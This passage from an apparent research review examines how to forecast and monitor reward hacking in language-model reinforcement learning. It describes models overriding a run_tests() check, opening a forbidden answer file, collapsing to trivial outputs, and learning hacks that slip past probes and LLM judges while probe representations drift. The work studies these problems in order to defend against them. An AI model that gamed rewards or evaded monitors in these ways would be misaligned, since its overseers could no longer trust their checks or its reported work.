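*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) applied nearly all of these requirements to a different ability, induction, which is the ability to continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. If "blue lamp" appeared before, a model with this ability predicts "lamp" after the next "blue". Small transformers acquire induction quite suddenly, and researchers already knew that a component called the previous-token head forms first. This is an attention head that attends to the token just before the current one.

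Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The event to be predicted occurred when a model's advantage in predicting repeated text first reached a fixed level at two consecutive evaluations. The alarm went off when the score for the previous-token head reached 0.10. These fixed levels replaced an earlier rule that set the threshold at half of each run's own maximum. That rule had failed twice, once because of a single outlier late in training.

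The models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms came in almost the same order as the events (rank correlation 0.977). The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to the event. A forecast based only on the training settings would have predicted the same step for all 30 runs.

Howe then tested the training loss on the same task, using the best threshold chosen in hindsight. The rank correlation was again 0.977, but the median lead was 50 steps, and in some cases the alarm came after the event. A rule that detects an event as it happens will rank the runs correctly without giving anyone time to act. Howe had planned to measure success by correlation alone, and by that measure the internal signal only tied with the loss. Howe reports this and recommends always giving correlation and lead together.

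Howe also used 15 of the runs to calculate a forecast interval, which put the event 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The event fell within this interval in all 15 of the other runs. Howe then kept the interval fixed for two blind tests. In each, Howe recorded the whole rule, then trained new models and scored them once. The interval was correct in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetitive text, and in 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. The combined result of 19 out of 20 is compatible with any true success rate above about 78%.

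This test would not have been possible with public models. Howe examined five sets of checkpoints from the Pythia family of language models, and all five acquired induction after the same amount of text, apparently because they shared the relevant training settings. The previous-token head appeared before induction in these models and in two generations of OLMo models. But with only one run per set of settings, nobody can tell whether induction comes earlier when the previous-token head does.

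### Where the forecasts failed

The rule raised no false alarms on fifteen negative runs. Howe trained ten models on the same language without repetition, which removes the reason to learn induction, and five with a single layer, which cannot support it. However, the runs without repetition were easy to classify because the previous-token head hardly formed in them. Its score peaked at 0.061, well below the threshold.

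Howe then designed a language to make the rule raise false alarms. In it, the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition, so a previous-token head is useful for something other than induction. The alarm went off in all ten runs where the model could not learn induction, as Howe had predicted. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, found the same kind of problem in other fields, where some classes of systems always show warning signals although no sudden change is coming.

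A stricter rule, which required both the previous-token head and a partial improvement in behaviour at the same evaluation, gave no false alarms in the ten trap runs. In runs where the model could learn induction, its median lead was 1,900 steps. Howe counts 33 negative runs without a false alarm for this kind of combined rule, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to nearly 9%. But most of those runs were easy, and only the ten trap runs clearly tested the rule. Ten runs without a false alarm are consistent with a rate of up to 26%.

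The fixed interval also failed. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, multiplied the gap between alarm and event by 2.27. That would make the gap around 2,200 steps, far outside the predicted 825 to 1,125. Halving the batch size had a similar effect. Howe then looked back over 80 runs and noticed that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the event. A new rule based on this pattern predicted that the event would come at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, the rule was correct in all five runs.

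That interval is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, nearly as wide as the range of events in the original 30 runs. The five new events fell between 1.16 and 1.23 times the alarm step, so a narrower interval might work, but five runs are too few to set one.

Howe's earlier work on grokking, the sudden jump in accuracy on new examples, produced more failures. It used 466 training runs, some with interventions that changed the timing of the jump by up to a factor of 100. Thresholds fitted to arithmetic tasks did not work on image recognition, and vice versa. A signal that needed no labelled examples appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning. When Howe tested it on fresh runs, it gave false alarms, and it turned out to be mostly detecting the interventions. Without this further test, a researcher would have reported a long lead for a signal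 that could not predict the jump.

Howe did the study alone on one consumer graphics card and recorded the plans in Howe's own public repository. The models trained for the forecasts had at most two layers. More importantly, researchers had already worked out which component comes before induction, and nobody has done that for exploits. Repeated text was also available throughout Howe's runs, whereas a model in reinforcement learning has to produce an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. The gap between alarm and onset could therefore be far less regular than it was for induction.

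### What would a negative run be for an exploit?

The simplest negative run repeats the training with the flaw repaired. Wong and colleagues trained models this way alongside the ones that hacked, with ten seeds for each. The prompt in their coding environment includes the name of the function that will check the answer, run_tests(), and a model can replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. They also built a medical advice environment that gives half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and a biography-writing environment in which adding false facts can raise the score.

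Wong and colleagues chose tasks on which a model can still improve after the repair. The model in the negative run therefore also changes a great deal during training, which makes the comparison much more demanding. If a probe responds to longer answers or better code, its score will rise in that run too, and the false alarms will reveal the flaw. A run with random rewards would be a much easier test, because the model can do little honest learning.

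The repair should remove the flaw and change nothing else. Wong and colleagues added the sentence about run_tests() to the prompt as part of the loophole. If a researcher removed that sentence along with the flaw, a probe could distinguish the two kinds of run from the prompt alone, much as Howe's label-free signal detected the interventions. A better repair would keep the sentence and have the harness ignore any replacement function. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* has a more serious version of this problem, because most of its negative cases come from models trained on entirely different data.

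A second kind of negative run keeps the flaw but prevents the model from exploiting it. For example, the harness could accept any test report marked as a pass, while the computer running the code prevents the model from changing the report. The model might recognise the flaw and even try to exploit it, but no attempt would earn a reward. An alarm in such a run would show that the signal responds to recognition or attempts, and cannot by itself predict successful hacking.

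A false-alarm test for Beigi and colleagues' joint score would be easy to design. A researcher could use a sound reward to train a model to review test suites and report what they fail to check. The model would presumably get better at explaining exploits because its task requires it, and its joint score would rise. If the score passed 0.35 in most of these runs, an alarm based on it would need a second condition, as Howe's did.

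Runs in which hacking could have emerged but didn't are harder to classify. CHERRL had two, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the model might have found the exploit with more training, so an alarm in those runs could be early rather than false. Deng and colleagues assign an onset at the final step to any run that never reaches a 50% hack rate. This works well enough for forecasting typical onset times, but it treats a run that was about to hack the same as one that never would. The label "negative" also needs checking, because buggy programs can look like hacks, as they did in EleutherAI's reinforcement learning runs.

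Compute is an obstacle, though a manageable one for small models. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs, on models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, took about 9,000 GPU-hours, or 28 per run. At that average, the 59 negative runs needed to establish a 5% false-alarm rate would take about 1,600. A company training its largest model has only one run and no repaired copy to compare it with. It would have to set the alarm threshold on smaller models and hope that it still applied to the largest, and several of Howe's forecasts failed at that step.

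### What can an ablation add?

Beigi and colleagues removed their three directions from the model's activations, a method called ablation, and the model hacked less as a result. This makes it less likely that the directions reflect only a by-product of hacking, such as longer answers.

Causal evidence is most useful when the training recipe changes. In Howe's grokking runs, the overall size of the weights forecast the jump well in ordinary training, but its median lead dropped to zero when interventions held the size fixed. Another forecaster combined a direct measure of what the model had learned with a range of weight sizes taken from earlier causal experiments, and it kept a median lead of 12,400 steps under the same interventions.

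An ablation provides little evidence about timing, though, because it shows only what the model relies on at the checkpoint tested. A component required for a later behaviour can form without that behaviour ever following. For example, these models use the previous-token head as part of induction, but the head formed in all ten trap runs in which induction was impossible.

A signal can also give good warning without causing what it predicts, as a falling barometer does before a storm. Even if removing a direction during training delayed hacking, researchers would still need separate runs to measure how often an alarm based on that direction was wrong.

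### How the exploit studies compare

None of the exploit studies below reports a lead in training steps at a stated false-alarm rate. Deng and colleagues come closest to a full forecasting test, but they use no internal signals. They chose four orderings of the training problems because a simulator predicted late hacking, then trained real models on them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. Lyu and colleagues' ten advance predictions also relied only on behaviour. Among the studies of internal signals, only Beigi and colleagues' reports a lead measured in training steps.

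Meek et al. and Wilhelm et al. studied warnings within a single task or response, so several of the requirements do not apply to their work. Elliott et al. studied policy changes without an exploit. Howe's study is in the last row for comparison.

| Study | Event to predict | Signal available in time? | Negative runs | Repeated runs | Compared with | New runs, scored once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
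| Beigi and colleagues | Hack rate of 25% at two evaluations | Answers yes; activation directions no | No false-alarm rate | Number not given | Current hack rate | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Onset from 12 preset threshold pairs | No, needs the finished log | Two, not used to test the detector | One per setting | Reasoning monitors and coding agents | No |
| EleutherAI | Exploit rate above 10% at any later point | Yes, with examples of the exploits | Ten cases, eight from other training data | One model per dataset | Other sources of prefixes | No |
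| Deng and colleagues | Hack rate of 50% | Yes, before training | Non-hacking runs given the final step as onset | Ten per recipe | Five real runs | Yes, for four orderings |
| Meek and colleagues | A hacking edit within a task | Yes, within the task | Turns without a hack | Not applicable | Average and peak scores | No |
| Wilhelm and colleagues | A hacking response | Yes, within the response | Model with no hacking data | Several fine-tuning runs | No rival warning | No |
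| Elliott and colleagues | None; tracks changes of policy | No alarm rule | None | 25 | Regret | No |
| Howe | Induction at a fixed level | Yes | 33 | 30, plus the blind tests | Training loss | Yes, three times |

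## Do probes stay accurate when training continues or makes use of them?

Each training step changes the model's weights, so the same program can produce different activations at different checkpoints. A developer who sets an alarm threshold before training is therefore assuming that a probe's score will mean the same thing 150 steps later. The assumption is even harder to defend if the score also affects the reward, because training may then lower the score without reducing the hacking.

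### A frozen probe or a new one at each checkpoint

A frozen probe keeps its original direction. If the model's representation of hacking turns away from that direction by an angle $\theta$, the gap between hacks and honest work along it shrinks by a factor of $\cos\theta$. In the simplest case, where activations have the same normal spread in every direction,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\cos\theta}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

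where $\delta$ is the gap in standard deviations and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. With $\delta = 2$, the AUROC is 0.92 at first, 0.76 after a turn of 60°, and 0.5 after 90°. An alarm based on this probe could stay silent while hacking spread.

Real probes can stay more accurate than the formula predicts. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B to avoid harmful answers. In one run, the direction for harmfulness turned by about 50°. The formula would predict a fall in AUROC from 0.87 to about 0.77, but the original probe still reached 0.84. Wu and Tang's directions hardly turned during reinforcement learning.

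A frozen probe can also fail because the model starts to write a kind of hack that the probe's training examples didn't include. In Wong and colleagues' biography environment, a probe caught 68% of the false statements in its own data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training.

Refitting the probe at every checkpoint helps with both problems, but a refitted probe measures how well the current activations separate current hacks from honest work. Its AUROC could be 0.98 whether the hack rate was 1% or 60%. Its scores also change scale with each fit, so a rise between two checkpoints may come from the refit and not from a change in the model. Refitting also requires labelled hacks, and at a hack rate of 1%, a batch of 256 rollouts contains only two or three. If those few happen to be shorter than the honest answers, the new probe may learn to detect length.

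Refitting is more useful as a check on the frozen probe. The developer keeps a fixed set of labelled texts, runs them through the current checkpoint, and tests both the frozen and refitted probes on them. If only the refitted probe works, the information is still there but has moved. If both fail, Fel and colleagues suggest trying a nonlinear probe, then another layer, and finally a separate model that reads the text.

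### How a score can enter training

The simplest use of a score in training is to subtract it from the reward as a penalty. Another is to filter, which means leaving flagged rollouts out of the update. A developer can also let the training algorithm calculate how each weight affects the score and adjust the weights accordingly. The full gradient of the average score $s$ then has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}\big[s(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla s(\tau)\big]$$

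Here $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the model writes rollout $\tau$. Moving the weights against the first part makes high-scoring rollouts rarer, while moving them against the second lowers the scores of those rollouts, even if the model is no less likely to write them. An ordinary penalty uses only the first part, because GRPO treats the score as a fixed number, so it does not directly train the model to change how it represents a given text.

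### The first benchmark

In December 2025, Wong and colleagues published an early version of their coding environment with the run_tests() loophole. Before training, Qwen3-4B replaced or tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its answers. When trained without any intervention, it learned the exploit in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and ended up hacking about 79% of the time.

The researchers then tried three monitors, each as a penalty and as a filter, with three runs per combination. The ground-truth monitor used the true labels for which answers were hacks. The probe was a logistic regression trained on examples of this exploit and similar ones, and it had an AUROC of 0.99. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5.

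| Monitor | Used as a penalty | Used as a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Hack rate about 0% | Hack rate 0.9% |
| Probe | No run hacked | One run hacked |
| Judge | Hacking mostly suppressed | Two runs hacked |

During training, the judge caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, but only about half of its verdicts were right. It also slowed the model's learning of honest coding, because many honest answers lost reward or were left out of the updates.

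No run trained with the probe penalty had more than three hacks, even though the probe's accuracy during training was only 80%. A ground-truth monitor with 10% of its labels flipped at random did worse, with one of its three runs learning to hack. The researchers suggested that the probe might be detecting precursors of hacking, which would help with early warning. But those precursors could be failed attempts to overwrite the tests, which anyone can find by reading the code.

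### Ten seeds and a more general probe

The 2026 study repeated each experiment with ten seeds and doubled the coding runs to 400 steps. Its main probe was also more realistic, because the researchers trained it on general examples of deception instead of on the exploit itself. The model still learned to hack in most runs, whether the penalty came from this probe or from a larger judge, Qwen3 235B.

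To find out why, Wong and colleagues passed the same answers through the original model and the trained one. If the probe misses a hack even with the original model's activations, the trained model has learned to write a kind of text that the probe never handled well. If the probe's score drops only with the trained model's activations, training has changed the model's representation of the text. In every run with a probe penalty, the model first learned to write hacks that the probe missed, and its representation changed only after hacking was already common.

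That movement is surprising because the penalty did not use the second part of the gradient. On the probe's scale of 0 to 1, scores for the same text fell by 0.24 on average. They dropped at layer 22, where the probe was, and somewhat at layer 18, but not at layers 9, 27 or 35.

A probe trained on the exploit itself was much better at preventing hacks, but it also degraded. The researchers built it from three earlier runs and used it as a penalty in new ones. When they repeated the three original seeds, the probe's scores for the same text did not change. With seven new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems, the scores fell by 0.32, though the penalty still suppressed hacking. The 2025 benchmark did not measure this drift, so its successful probe may have been degrading too.

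A monitor's errors matter more when training can learn their pattern. Monitors with random errors and an accuracy of 70% or 90% did at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy. Suppose a correct answer earns 3.5 points, a wrong one that compiles earns 0.5, and the penalty is 3. With a 90% accurate monitor, a hack earns 0.8 on average:

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns an average reward of about 1.25, after allowing for false alarms. Honest work therefore earns a higher average reward than hacking, but only on problems the model solves more than 20% of the time. If the model finds a style of hack the monitor always misses, each hack of that style earns the full 3.5.

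This arithmetic also helps explain why easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. Every unmonitored run on the hardest of three datasets learned to hack, but only 60% did on the easiest, and those started about 70 steps later on average.

### Stronger penalties and answers that stopped trying

Hacking spread when penalties were weak, but stronger penalties increased the training pressure to evade the probe. Filtering avoided the drift entirely, though hacks that the probe already missed could still become common. Even perfect filtering failed in four of ten runs. It removed every successful hack but left in failed attempts and correct answers that also overwrote the tests, so training could still reinforce overwriting them.

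With the strongest penalties, some models stopped trying to solve the problems. Wong and colleagues count this collapse in correct answers as hacking, even without the known exploit. It happened in 12 of 670 runs, including 40% of those in which the penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer. One model returned its input unchanged, and another printed "Hello, world!". Such answers received little reward but avoided the penalty, so they had the highest reward in a group of heavily penalised rollouts, and GRPO reinforced them. In the collapsed runs that were trained against a probe, probe scores for the same text fell by 0.62 on average.

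In these runs, a developer watching only the probe would have seen its alarms disappear. A count of hacks would not have revealed the problem either, because the known exploit was absent, but the falling rate of correct answers would have.

### Goodfire's internal reward

In Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had already used probe scores in training. They rewarded a model according to its internal features to reduce false statements, and the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards. The standard objection to such training, repeated in the forum post *goodfire and training on interpretability*, is that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

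Fel and colleagues tested this on a reward exploit in November 2026. Their model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It was told only a range containing the target, and the exact value was in a file it was forbidden to open. The model could earn the full reward honestly, because the target was always the lowest number in the range.

The researchers scored every token along a direction for hacking and took each rollout's highest score. They compared it with the other 31 rollouts for the same problem and subtracted the result, scaled, from the reward:

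$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda\,\frac{M_i - \text{mean}(M)}{\text{std}(M)}$$

Here $M_i$ is the highest score in rollout $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of rollouts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. A penalty based on a random direction changed nothing. Every penalty based on a hacking direction nearly eliminated the cheating, and honest success reached 96% to 98%. The effect carried over to chess puzzles, where the trained models opened a forbidden solution file in at most 0.4% of episodes, compared with 30% before training.

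When gradients let training adjust the activations directly to lower the probe's score, the original probe's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on the two classes) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 in 150 updates. Without that gradient path, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A refitted probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case, so the information was still present but represented differently. These tests used text from the original model, so they measure changes in representation but not whether the probe would catch a new kind of hack.

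The honest shortcut may explain why the penalty worked much better here than in Wong and colleagues' coding runs. Once the model had found the shortcut, opening the file offered no extra reward. On the hard programming problems in Wong and colleagues' runs, hacking remained the easiest way to score well, so training kept reinforcing whatever got past the monitor.

### When does a probe wear out?

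The two studies use different measures, but they give a fairly consistent picture:

| How training used the score | What happened to the original probe |
|---|---|
| Not at all; an outside judge ranked the answers | AUROC 0.86–0.87, from 0.87 (Fel and colleagues, harmfulness) |
| As a filter | No drift, but hacks it already missed could spread (Wong and colleagues) |
| As a reward, with activations from a frozen copy of the model | AUROC 0.84–0.85, from 0.87 (Fel and colleagues, harmfulness) |
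| As a penalty, without gradients through the probe | Balanced accuracy 0.87–0.90, from 0.98 (Fel and colleagues); scores for the same text down 0.24 (Wong and colleagues) |
| With gradients through the probe | Balanced accuracy 0.57, from 0.98; AUROC 0.58–0.64, from 0.87 (Fel and colleagues) |

A probe loses accuracy fastest when training can change the activations it reads, and longer training makes this worse. After 400 updates with gradients passed through a harmfulness probe, the original probe's AUROC had fallen to 0.30, worse than guessing. Scoring with a frozen copy of the model keeps the probe much more accurate, but the model being trained can still learn to write text that merely scores well. In long runs with this method, answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals.

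Frequent refitting can also hide a feature from linear probes if the refitted direction affects training. In a toy network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed whatever direction carried an unwanted feature. When they updated the direction every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt the feature in a form that a linear probe could read. When they updated it at least every 10 steps, a linear probe found almost nothing, but the network still used the feature and a nonlinear probe could recover it almost perfectly. This result comes from a single run. Refitting a probe only to monitor the network would not have this effect, because it leaves training unchanged.

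### Separate probes for watching and for training

Once the probe affects the reward, a falling score may mean that the model is hacking less or that the probe is losing sensitivity. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, a penalty with a low threshold flagged about 60% of rollouts at first, although none was a hack. By step 400 it flagged almost nothing, and scores for the same text had fallen by 0.2. A real hack would probably have scored lower by then than at the start. An early-warning threshold chosen before training would no longer have been valid, even though the model had never learned to hack.

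A developer who wants both a penalty and an alarm therefore needs at least two monitors, which should have different weaknesses. Wong and colleagues found that when a model learned hacks that got past Qwen3 235B, those hacks also got past judges not used in training. Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. Probes at distant layers held up better in the coding runs, but when Fel and colleagues passed gradients through their harmfulness probe at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward.

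An alarm puts some selection pressure on training even when it isn't part of the reward. If a developer rewinds the run and changes the settings whenever the alarm goes off, the run that eventually continues is one that didn't trigger it, possibly because the probe missed the exploit. This pressure is much weaker than that of a penalty, because choosing among eight restarts amounts to three yes-or-no decisions, while a penalty in the coding environment acts on more than 100,000 rollouts over 400 steps. Fixing the flaw before resuming weakens the pressure further, since the exploit then no longer earns reward.

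Probes that aren't used in the reward may also detect something that the penalised probe misses. In one run with a penalty at layer 22, Wong and colleagues saw scores near the end of the network rise early in training, before any visible hacking, then fall as the drift at layer 22 began. An early-warning system would need a rise like this, but without the same measurement in a negative run, we can't tell whether the rise was related to the exploit.
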